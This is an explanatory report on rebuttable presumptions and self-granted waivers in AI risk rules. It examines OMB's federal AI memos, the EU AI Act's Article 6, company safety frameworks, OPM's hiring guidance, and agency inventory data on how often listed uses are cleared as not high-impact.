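# Rebuttable presumptions and self-granted waivers in AI risk rules

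## What are a rebuttable presumption and a self-granted waiver?

A rebuttable presumption is a rule that treats something as true until someone shows otherwise. Rules on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on one. The rule-maker publishes a list of uses, such as screening job applicants or identifying crime suspects, and presumes that every use on the list (a "listed use") is high-risk. High-risk uses require safeguards, including testing the system before it goes live and monitoring it afterwards.

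The same rules often let the regulated party avoid some or all of the safeguards. It may make a not-high-risk determination, which is a decision that its listed use does not meet the rule's definition of high risk, so the safeguards never apply. Or it may obtain a waiver, which is a decision that the use is high-risk but need not meet one or more of the safeguards. A waiver is self-granted when the organisation that must apply the safeguard also decides to waive it. An exemption differs from both because the rule-maker writes it into the rule in advance for a whole class of activity, such as research, and nobody in that class has to assess their own system's risk.

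### How a presumption works

Under a legal presumption, once someone establishes one fact, called the basic fact, a court accepts another, called the presumed fact, without direct proof. Rebuttal is evidence that the presumed fact is false in the case at hand.

*Dick v. New York Life Insurance Co.*, an insurance dispute that reached the US Supreme Court in 1959, illustrates the parts of a rebuttable presumption. The policy covered accidental death, and the insured died of a gunshot wound. North Dakota law presumed that such a death was an accident. The basic fact was a death by gunshot under a valid policy, the presumed fact was accident, and the insurer could rebut it by showing suicide.

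How strong that showing must be depends on which burden the presumption shifts. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point or lose it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In ordinary speech, "burden of proof" can mean either. In civil cases in US federal courts, *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence shifts only the burden of producing evidence. A similar rule in the Idaho Rules of Evidence, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, requires enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) is stricter and requires the party opposing the presumption to prove that the presumed fact is more likely false than true.

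Suppose the insurer's evidence leaves the jury thinking suicide and accident are equally likely. In North Dakota the insurer pays. Under the federal approach the same evidence ends the presumption, and the claimant must persuade the jury that the death was an accident. The jury may still infer an accident from the circumstances, but the judge can no longer tell it to presume one.

Congress deliberately chose the weaker version. According to the official notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, the committee that drafted Rule 301 wanted presumptions to shift the burden of persuasion too. It rejected the "bursting bubble" theory, under which a presumption vanishes as soon as contrary evidence comes in, even if nobody believes that evidence, because this gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House of Representatives proposed a middle course, in which juries would treat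 the presumption itself as evidence. The Senate thought this would confuse juries, and its version became law. Anyone who writes a list of high-risk AI uses must also decide how hard it should be to get off the list.

### Three settings

In an AI rule, the basic fact is that a use is on the list, and the presumed fact is that the use is high-risk. A party rebuts the presumption by showing that its use does not meet the rule's definition of high risk. It can also dispute the basic fact by arguing that its use is not on the list.

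US federal agencies follow AI rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The memo now in force, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be "high-impact", including controlling robots' movements and making federal employment decisions. An agency can rebut the presumption for a listed use by finding that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. The previous memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, already had categories of AI that agencies had to presume would affect people's rights or safety. Under the current memo, high-impact uses must meet seven minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and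 a route of appeal. The agency's own Chief AI Officer (CAIO), who oversees its use of AI, decides whether to grant waivers from these practices.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law that applies to private companies. Its Annex III lists stand-alone uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 6*, these uses count as high-risk unless the provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and it must document its conclusion before doing so. This route is usually called the Article 6(3) exemption, but in substance it is a not-high-risk determination, since the provider denies the risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification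 of high-risk AI systems* still includes the duty to document.

Finally, AI companies write rules for themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and a capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include security controls and filters that block dangerous exchanges. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. These rules only loosely resemble a presumption, because the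 company tests a new model to decide whether it has reached the threshold, rather than assuming at the start that it is dangerous. But the organisation that wants to release the model still makes that decision.

### Who judges the rebuttal

In the insurance case, the insurer presented its evidence, the claimant contested it, and a court with no financial stake decided. AI rules often don't provide for an independent decision-maker. The agency or company that wants to use or sell the system gathers and judges the evidence itself, and a ruling in its own favour saves it work and delay.

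When the party with the burden is also the judge, it has nobody else to persuade, and its burden of producing evidence becomes a duty to write down its reasons. OMB's memo and the European Commission's text both require a written record of a not-high-risk determination, but neither sets a standard of proof. There is not always an opponent either. OMB's memo creates no rights for the public, so a job applicant rejected by an agency cannot use it to enforce the presumption.

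There are some checks on these decisions. An agency's CAIO can reverse a determination at any time, and OMB can ask to see it. National authorities in the EU can demand the provider's documentation. But these checks mostly come after the decision, and they happen only if someone chooses to carry them out.

Companies that judge their own models do not always rule in their own favour. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was its first to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it therefore needed stronger safeguards. One such decision does not show how often companies will rule against their own convenience. Anthropic, which assesses its own models, thinks that in the long run third parties should probably determine which safety arguments are adequate.

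### Five ways a safeguard can fail to apply

A high-risk use can end up without a safeguard through a determination, a waiver, or another route. These routes differ in how much an organization admits by using them.

| Route | What it concedes about the risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Not-high-risk determination | Nothing. The decider denies that the listed use is high-risk. | In the US, an agency official, who notifies the CAIO. In the EU, the provider. |
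| Waiver | The use is high-risk, but a given safeguard would raise overall risk or block critical operations. | In the US, the agency's CAIO. |
| Time extension | The use is high-risk and needs the safeguard, but later. | The rule-maker: OMB or the EU's legislators. |
| Pilot or research exemption | For a pilot, that the use may be high-risk, though on a small scale and for a short time. For research, nothing either way. | The rule-maker defines the class. In the US, the CAIO certifies each pilot; research needs no certificate. |
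| Change to the rule by its author | Nothing about any particular use. The duty itself changes. | OMB for federal agencies; the company for its own safety framework. |

A determination is more favorable to the regulated party than a waiver because it removes every safeguard at once and leaves no record that the use was dangerous. A waiver removes only the safeguards it names, and it records that an official thought the use was high-risk and went ahead without those safeguards.

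Time extensions seem milder than these, but they can cover far more systems. The EU moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amending regulation by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another law firm, Cooley, gives 27 July 2026 as the day the regulation entered into force, six days before the original deadline. US agencies' compliance deadline also moved, from December 2024 to April 2026, according to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) by the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

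OMB limits the pilot exemption to small, short programmes that let people opt out where possible, and it still expects them to follow the minimum practices wherever practicable. The memo doesn't cover research unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency's use.

Changing the rule is the hardest route for outsiders to see, because it leaves no decision about a particular system for them to inspect. Brookings noted that when OMB rewrote its list in 2025, it dropped some entries on election infrastructure and on imitating a person's likeness without consent. Such uses can still be high-impact if they meet the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that they are. Companies write the frameworks that bind them. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting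 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. A rewrite can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, and the same article describes new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

### Why use a list, and why allow rebuttal?

Lists give certainty, because a software company can read Annex III before it writes any code and learn that hiring tools attract scrutiny. If the rule had only a definition, such as "significant effect on rights", every company and agency would have to argue from scratch about which uses it covers. The drafters of Rule 301 named fairness, policy and probability as grounds for presumptions, and all three apply reasonably well to AI rules. Most uses on a sensible list probably are risky, and it seems fair to ask the party that runs a system to make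 its case first, since it holds most of the evidence about how the system behaves.

A list sorts AI systems by subject, which is a crude guide to harm. "Hiring", for example, covers both software that ranks candidates and software that reformats the dates on their forms. Article 6 allows for this by letting the European Commission add grounds for rebuttal where there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. OMB likewise accepts that an AI tool can be used in a listed activity without its output being the basis for the decision.

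If uses on a list are hard to exempt, people may also avoid useful tools. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, made that argument in August 2026, when it advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including support for evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memo was meant for "overly cautious" agencies that had assumed any AI in hiring fell under the stricter standard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that it allows a tool to heavily influence an outcome without being classed as high-impact.

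Anex-Ries also pointed out that the high-impact label does not forbid a tool, and OPM's memo tells agencies the same. This weakens the argument from caution somewhat. An agency that wrongly labels a harmless tool high-impact takes on unnecessary testing, paperwork and delay, whereas wrongly clearing a harmful tool hurts the applicants.

### A tool that sorts job applications

Hiring software is a good test case. It is also timely, because OPM is exploring new AI tools for the government's own recruitment platforms, as Robles (2026) reported in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*. The facts below are hypothetical.

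An employer advertises 20 jobs and receives 2,000 applications. It uses a tool that a software company built on another firm's large language model. The tool compares each application with the job description, writes a three-sentence summary, and gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100. It then ranks all 2,000 applicants by score.

A recruiter works down the list from the top. She reads the first 200 summaries, opens about 80 of those applications in full, and invites 40 people to interview. She can change any score and open any file, but she rarely changes a score and has no time for the other 1,800 files. The recruiter, rather than the tool, rejects applicants, and she approves the rejections in one batch. The applicants never learn their scores. The software company tested the tool on past applications from a different employer. Nobody has checked whether it gives lower scores to older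 applicants or to people who took years out of work.

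## How can a US agency decide that a listed use is not high-impact?

The Office of Management and Budget's current memo on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 from 2024. Under M-25-21, an agency official removes a listed use from the high-impact category by writing down why it does not meet the definition and sending that document to the agency's chief AI officer. The official does not need the chief AI officer's approval. The usual reason given is that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for any decision, a phrase that both memos use but neither defines.

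### From definition to determination

Under the definition that OMB uses, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and if that decision or action has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- the ability to obtain essential services or resources from the government
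- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- assets of strategic value, including classified information

A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision and that decision has serious effects. A tool that decides which meeting room to book does not qualify because the decision is trivial. Nor does a spell-checker used on an asylum ruling, because its output is not a basis for the ruling.

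Seven of the memo's 15 listed categories mainly concern physical safety: critical infrastructure, moving machines, weapons and active defence, hazardous substances, the design of equipment that could endanger people if it failed, healthcare, and the security of government buildings. The other eight are sanctions and export controls, limits on protected speech, law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals, biometric identification in public spaces, access to federal services and benefits, federal employment, and some language translation. OMB warns that the list is incomplete and that the definition determines whether a use is high-impact.

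To rebut the presumption, "an appropriate agency official" must send the CAIO written documentation. OMB does not specify who is appropriate. Elsewhere in the memo, it tells agency heads to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks, and encourages them to choose officials accountable for the mission that the AI serves. A decent argument for delegating is that the manager of a benefits office knows how her staff use a tool, while the CAIO of a large department cannot study every tool closely. But the same manager may have asked for the tool, and she would have to find the time and staff for the safeguards if its use were deemed high-impact.

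The CAIO must keep a central record of determinations. The CAIO can reverse a determination only to find that a use is high-impact. OMB sets no deadline for reading the notices and does not require the CAIO to respond to them.

The memo is inconsistent about what OMB receives. In the body, CAIOs provide determinations "upon request". In the table of actions at the end, agencies must "report directly to OMB any determinations and waivers" that they grant or revoke, annually and within 30 days of significant modifications, but the paragraph cited in the table covers only waivers. The row may be left over from M-24-10, which required agencies to report each determination within 30 days. OMB's later reporting instructions follow the body of the memo.

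Finally, each agency must publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow. An agency that has made no determinations must say so publicly. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole procedure.

### A circular presumption

The opening sentence of OMB's list contains a drafting flaw. The presumption of high impact covers AI in the 15 categories only if that AI "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action."

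An agency that wants to rebut the presumption will normally argue that its AI is not a principal basis for a decision. If the agency is right, the presumption never applied, so there was nothing to rebut. If it is wrong, half of the definition of high-impact is already met before the presumption applies. North Dakota's presumption that a gunshot death was an accident would work the same way if it applied only after the claimant had shown that nobody intended the death.

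Read literally, the presumption covers only whether the decision has a significant effect, which is rarely in doubt for hiring, policing or asylum. It leaves out the contested question of how far the decision rests on the AI.

This matters because an agency leaves a record when it makes a determination, but not when it finds that the use was never on the list. Suppose two agencies buy the same tool and both believe that its output is not a principal basis for anything. Each can cite the memo's text for a different approach. One treats the tool as a listed use, notifies its CAIO and publishes a summary. The other reads the opening sentence literally, marks the tool "not high-impact" and publishes no reasons.

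Other passages favour the agency that leaves a written record. In its instructions on determinations, OMB describes the 15 categories as "automatically presumed to be high-impact", without mentioning a principal basis. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in one of these categories without meeting the definition, which makes most sense if the categories are broader than the definition. Several entries also describe advice rather than decisions, such as recommending disciplinary action, preparing risk assessments of foreign nationals, and translating for "an interaction that directly informs an agency decision or action". It would be odd for OMB to list advisory uses and exclude most of them in the opening sentence.

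The better reading is therefore that the category alone triggers the presumption. The flaw in the text looks accidental, since the same paragraph also gives the wrong section number for the definition. Some agencies already follow the broader reading. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) labels some tools "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" because it thinks they are not a principal basis for decisions. But an agency can still defend the literal reading by citing the text, which OMB has not corrected.

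### How much influence makes a principal basis?

OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* analyzed how DHS applied the same phrase under the 2024 memo. It argued that the phrase, read plainly, requires only that an output be an important factor in a decision, and noted that neither OMB nor DHS had publicly explained the standard further.

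Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot clear a tool merely because an employee signs off. OMB also accepts that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, or when it works in the background and nobody notices that it made a choice. The footnote, however, supports excluding AI that forms part of a listed process without being a principal basis for the decision. These statements are compatible, but they don't settle whether AI is high-impact in the most common arrangement, where a person looks at its output and usually goes along with it.

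The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tended to decide in its own favour when judging whether a listed use is high-impact. Its border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), has a system that detects movement and distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. DHS decided that the system did not affect rights because an agent reviews its output before acting. Just Security replied that the system's whole purpose is to start a chain of events that ends with agents finding and detaining people.

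A more recent example is harder to judge. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), also part of DHS, uses a tool called ELITE, built with Palantir technology, to extract information from records such as warrants. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS determined that ELITE was not high-impact because it produces only "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. The argument is reasonable, since a standardised address is not a reason to arrest anyone, but a wrong address could send officers to the wrong home. The principal-basis test concerns what a decision is based on, so it can miss harm caused by carrying the decision out.

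Just Security objects to the test itself for a related reason. Border officers often combine the outputs of several systems, so each output may be too small a part of the decision to count as principal, even if the officers rely on software for most of what they know. Just Security would apply basic safeguards to any AI used in such operations. DHS initially took a similar position, presuming that every immigration-related use affected rights, but then withdrew many of those labels. The broader approach would cover the combined systems, but it would also require testing and impact assessments for a good deal of harmless office software.

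### What OMB changed in 2025

The 2024 memo already used the principal-basis test in both of its definitions, and DHS's narrow reading of the test dates from then. The changes since then are mostly in how a use gets on the list and the procedure for taking it off.

OMB used two categories in 2024. AI was "rights-impacting" if it was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on a specific person's or entity's rights, opportunities or access to services. It was "safety-impacting" if it produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety. Each category had its own list of presumed uses, and rights-impacting AI had to meet extra requirements, such as telling people when AI had contributed to a decision against them.

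| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Agency discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that the list covers | AI used to "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity | AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category | Wider |
| Who makes a determination | The CAIO, who may not delegate it | "An appropriate agency official" | Wider |
| What it must rest on | A "documented context-specific and system-specific risk assessment" | "Written documentation" | Wider |
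| Reporting to OMB | Within 30 days, with evidence | On request, according to the body of the memo | Wider |
| Renewal | The agency certifies it every year | No fixed review, though the CAIO can reverse it | Wider |
| Publication | Summary and justification | Summary and justification | Unchanged |

The change in the first row created the circularity. "Significantly influence" is a lower bar than "principal basis", so the presumption in the 2024 lists covered AI that might not meet the definitions. An agency could concede that a tool influenced hiring, and so that the presumption applied, but still try to show that the tool's output was not a principal basis for the decisions.

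The procedural changes probably matter more. In 2024 a determination and a waiver required nearly the same work: a decision made personally by the CAIO, a risk assessment of the particular system, a report to OMB within 30 days and a yearly certification. M-25-21 keeps all of these requirements for waivers but drops them for determinations. A determination lifts every safeguard, yet it now takes less paperwork than waiving just one, and a less senior official can make it. An agency with a doubtful case therefore has a reason to prefer a determination.

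Some smaller changes make it easier to treat a use as not high-impact, and one makes it harder. Besides the entries on elections and likenesses, OMB removed emotion detection, the online monitoring of students and workplace surveillance from the list. It also cut the phrase "has the potential to" from the safety test, which makes it easier to dismiss a harm that is possible but unlikely. But OMB dropped the condition that a rights-impacting decision must concern "a specific individual or entity", so a tool that shapes policy for a whole neighbourhood is now easier to bring within the definition.

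Merging the two categories simplified the system but did not clearly loosen it. Anex-Ries told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that agencies would find the new version "significantly easier" because they have only one determination to make.

### The job-application tool under OPM's guidance

OPM's August 2026 hiring memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), gives the fullest official account of a principal basis. Kupor wrote it as OPM's director and consulted OMB, but his views do not bind agencies, and M-25-21 prevails if the memo conflicts with it.

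Under Kupor's test, whether AI is a principal basis for a decision depends on what "in fact supplies the justification" for it. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the justification generally comes from the official's review, and the AI is not a principal basis. If the official only approves what the AI produced, the justification comes from the AI, whatever the formal procedure. Kupor says that a claim of human review is not enough and that the documents must show independent judgment.

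His table of common hiring uses applies this in three steps. An agency asks whether the use is presumed high-impact or meets the definition of high-impact, then whether the output is a principal basis for a decision, and then what other conditions apply. An agency can fairly easily decide that drafting job announcements is not high-impact, provided that an official properly revises and adopts the draft. Screening résumés and scoring candidates are presumed high-impact, and an agency needs specific facts to decide otherwise.

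Suppose the employer with 20 jobs and 2,000 applications is a federal agency. Its tool summarises, scores and ranks the applicants, so it is presumed high-impact. OPM's conditions for the summaries are that an official reviews the whole application, not just the AI's account of it, and justifies the result from the underlying record. The recruiter opened about 80 applications. If she recorded her reasons, she can plausibly say that she justified those results from her own reading.

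She cannot say so for the rest. She never opened the applications of about 1,920 of the 1,960 people she rejected. She read summaries for 120 of these and nothing for the other 1,800, whose only recorded difference from the successful candidates is a lower score. Under Kupor's memo, the agency must treat a use as high-impact where officials "ratify AI outputs" without independently reviewing the record.

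OPM also expects each score to be traceable to the applicant's answers and to the agency's crediting plan, its approved scheme for rating candidates. The tool in the example compares applications with a job description and returns a number. Unless the software company can show how each number follows from an approved plan, the scores don't meet this condition, even if the recruiter certifies every one.

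So the agency should treat the tool as high-impact and apply the minimum practices, including testing before deployment. That testing would have to cover the agency's own use of the tool, not only the other employer's past applications. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that ICE was using OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates and had also labelled that use high-impact, though pre-deployment testing was still under way.

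An agency could meet OPM's conditions by having officials read all 2,000 applications and use the tool only to find the relevant passages. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 167 hours and remove much of the tool's benefit.

There may be an easier route, because Kupor allows an official to review how a score came about "in summary form". The software company could match each score to a crediting plan and give the recruiter a short breakdown, which she could certify in bulk. This should not be enough, since another of his conditions for scoring refers to the entirety of the applicant's package. But he does not say how many applications an official must open, and for résumé screening he accepts sampling to establish that the AI is accurate enough to rely on. An agency in a hurry could use both points to argue that bulk certification is sufficient.

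OPM's test also depends on which decisions the agency examines. The recruiter can justify all 40 interview invitations from the files, so a determination that describes only the invitations could look sound. But the ranking determined which files she opened. A strong candidate ranked 900th missed out on the job because of the score, and the agency will see this only if it examines the rejections. Kupor does ask for particular care with recommendations against an applicant.

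An official who still thinks the tool is not high-impact can use the model wording attached to the memo. It has a blank for the facts of the workflow, a box to tick for each outcome, and a promise to revisit the determination if the tool changes or an audit finds that the human review is not working as described. Kupor writes that an agency may overcome the presumption "only where a documented factual basis establishes" that the definition is not met. This standard is stricter than any in M-25-21, but he says he does not intend to add to OMB's requirements, so an agency could treat it as advice. OPM plans to cover AI in its oversight of agencies' hiring, which would give someone outside the agency a reason to check the facts.

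When an agency determines that a use is not high-impact, applicants keep their other protections. The agency must still apply veterans' preference correctly, accommodate disabilities and keep existing ways to have a finding of ineligibility reconsidered.

### What agencies publish about a determination

M-25-21 requires a public justification for each determination, and OMB promised detailed instructions for writing the summaries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives such instructions only for waivers. Agencies had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with its justification by 3 April 2026. An agency that keeps waived uses out of its public inventory must still publish how many there are, but there is no equivalent requirement for determinations.

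A determination that a listed use is not high-impact appears in the use case inventory, the public list of an agency's AI uses, as the answer to one multiple-choice question: "Is the AI use case high-impact?" *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' guide to the combined federal data, lists "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact" as one of the four recorded values. Readers can therefore see that an agency made a determination, but OMB's list of inventory fields has no space for the reason. Agencies have to answer the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses that they consider high-impact, so a determination also removes the need to answer those.

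The instructions were stricter a year earlier. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required CAIOs to recertify every active determination by 1 December 2024, submit a form to OMB for each one and publish the full list. But it explicitly required agencies to publish justifications only for waivers, although the 2024 memo required them for determinations too.

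The public had less chance to notice the change because OMB did not at first publish the 2025 instructions. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reported that OMB had put earlier versions online, but that FedScoop obtained the 2025 version independently.

Agencies can publish more than OMB's form requires. According to the *Glossary* of an online guide to DHS's inventory, the inventory includes a field for the justification. Outsiders learned from this field why DHS had cleared ELITE. But DHS does not always give a reason. When CBP changed its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool from high-impact to presumed but not high-impact, FedScoop found that the agency gave no justification and deleted the answers it had published about managing the tool's risks.

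## How often have US agencies removed listed uses from the high-impact category?

US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories. They marked 445 as high-impact and another 110 as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", the label for listed uses that an agency has decided do not meet the definition of high-impact. Agencies had therefore removed about 20 percent of the 555 uses with either label. AI Analytics, which works from OMB's machine-readable file, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* both give the figure of 110.

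Removal rates varied widely between agencies. DHS removed nearly half of its labelled uses, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed almost nine in ten. The rest of the government removed roughly one in nine.

### Why 20 percent is not an exact rebuttal rate

An exact rate would divide the listed uses that agencies cleared by all the listed uses they had. The inventories supply neither number.

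The 20 percent rate is more likely too low than too high. The 445 may include uses that meet OMB's definition of high-impact but are not on its list, and the inventory form does not distinguish them from listed uses. Excluding them would shrink the denominator and raise the rate. The 110 leave out any listed use that an agency marked simply "not high-impact", perhaps because the agency read the opening sentence of OMB's list literally or never compared the tool with the list. Counting those uses would also raise the rate.

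Some agencies, including the Department of Commerce and the General Services Administration, gave no risk labels. OMB's file also excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. About 41 percent of its entries describe systems that agencies have not yet deployed, so the labels on those entries are based on how agencies expect staff to use the systems.

Two sources agree on the 445 but differ on basic totals. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 41 reporting agencies and growth of 69 percent since 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 56 agencies and, because it starts from a lower total for 2024, growth of 105 percent.

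### Differences between departments

AI Analytics breaks the high-impact uses down by agency. The percentages below follow from its counts.

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
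| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 384 of the 445, partly because they treat patients, investigate crimes and police the border. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research, and that three uses it had thought potentially high-impact did not meet the criteria once it assessed them, which is a reasonable explanation for a space agency.

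But agencies also differ in how readily they apply the high-impact label. Veterans Affairs applied it to a voice bot for call centres. The FBI applied it to nine of its 50 AI uses, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. That is half the overall rate for the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, even though the FBI's main business, law enforcement, is on OMB's list.

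DHS uses determinations the most. In January 2026, FedScoop counted 51 high-impact uses among DHS's active systems and 46 that the department had presumed high-impact but later determined were not. That is a removal rate of 47 percent, and those 46 would make up about two-fifths of the government-wide total of 110.

DHS's removal rate was already high under the stricter procedure of 2024. Hysen (2024), then the department's chief AI officer, reported in *AI at DHS* that it had 39 uses affecting rights or safety and that he had removed another 27 from that category, or 41 percent of the combined total. He made each decision himself after the department's lawyers, privacy staff and civil rights office had reviewed the case. OMB's looser 2025 procedure can therefore explain only a small part of DHS's current rate.

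Hysen also published some of his reasoning. One tool he cleared warns people applying for a work permit when their photo is too poor to print on the card. They can ignore the warning, which has no effect on the application. The border surveillance towers were a harder case. He cleared them because agents review every alert, but wrote that he would change his mind if the software predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent agents out automatically. He still ordered the border agency to apply the minimum practices to the towers because of the public interest in them.

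By contrast, Hysen classified the Hurricane Score as rights-impacting. ICE used the score to predict whether people it had released would stop complying with monitoring. Officers treated it as one factor among many, and Hysen thought that was enough. He seems to have distinguished between software used to judge a person and software used only to locate one. The distinction is defensible, but it isn't in OMB's definition, and it matters less to someone whom agents detain because of an alert.

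### The same uses in 2024 and 2025

The share of uses under the stricter labels fell from 16.5 percent in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025, while the number of such uses rose from 351 to 445. The lower share is weak evidence that agencies became more lenient. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, mainly because it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent.

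Brookings made a better comparison by matching more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 (85 percent) became high-impact and 32 did not. Another eight uses that had neither label in 2024 became high-impact, including tools for medical billing and diagnosis. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded tools included software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices.

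In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. This is odd because both 2024 definitions already contained this test, so the agencies could have made the same argument a year earlier but did not.

The downgrades may reflect closer review. The 2024 lists were broader than the definitions, so an agency could accept the label without examining the definition closely. It then had to reconsider each use when OMB changed the categories. The Justice Department had promised on its inventory page, DOJ (2025), to re-evaluate its labels on a rolling basis. Alternatively, the agencies may have removed these uses because OMB had made it easier to do so. The downgrades would be the same under either explanation, so the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

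Matching by name also leaves out 144 (41 percent) of the 351 uses that carried a stricter label in 2024, because agencies had retired, renamed, merged or omitted them. These uses may have kept their labels at a different rate from the 207 that were matched, since an agency that renames a tool may also have changed what it does. Matching can also treat two different uses as one if a tool keeps its name but its purpose changes.

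Permanent identification numbers would solve most of this. OMB's form has a field for them, but OMB lets agencies delete that field from their public inventories.

### Health and Human Services

HHS reported 447 uses of AI in 2025, more than any other agency and up from 271 in 2024. It labelled two of them high-impact. In 2024 it had put four uses under the stricter labels, and none of them is high-impact now. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* traced what happened to those four uses.

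Two belonged to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for migrant children who are without their parents. One of these tools extracts certain facts about the parent from records of family separations and flags any that are missing. A legal settlement requires border officers to send the office these facts when they separate a child from a parent, but the facts arrive as free text and are sometimes incomplete. In its 2024 entry, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, HHS called the tool safety-impacting, even though staff made the final check.

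The 2025 entry describes much the same job. HHS now says the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and its output is not a principal basis for any significant decision. That reason is plausible for a tool that copies facts from one form to another, but it would have been equally plausible in 2024, and HHS does not explain what changed. Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), told FedScoop there is very little margin for error in this kind of work.

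The office's other tool handles notices of concern, which are reports about the safety of children who have left its care. The office receives hundreds a day and has too few staff to keep up. According to the 2024 entry, HHS's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, the AI would organise the text and recommend which notices staff should read first. A very similar 2025 entry is titled "Structuring Notice of Concern Data" and mentions only extraction and completeness checks. HHS again presumed the use was high-impact and then removed it from the category, for nearly the same reason.

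The inventory does not show whether HHS stopped ranking the notices or only deleted the sentence about ranking. If it stopped ranking them, its decision is much easier to defend. If it only deleted the sentence, its reason is wrong, because hundreds of notices arrive each day and the reading order can determine how long a child in danger waits for help. The use has a new title, so a comparison by name would also miss this downgrade.

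The remaining two tools belong to the Health Resources and Services Administration, a part of HHS that awards scholarships to future doctors and nurses. In 2024 HHS labelled both rights-impacting. One of them, according to HHS's *Scholarship Insight*, would point out themes, strengths and weaknesses in applicants' essays for human graders. In the 2025 entry, HHS gave this tool a weaker label but described a larger role for it, saying that it would "do the first cut at scoring".

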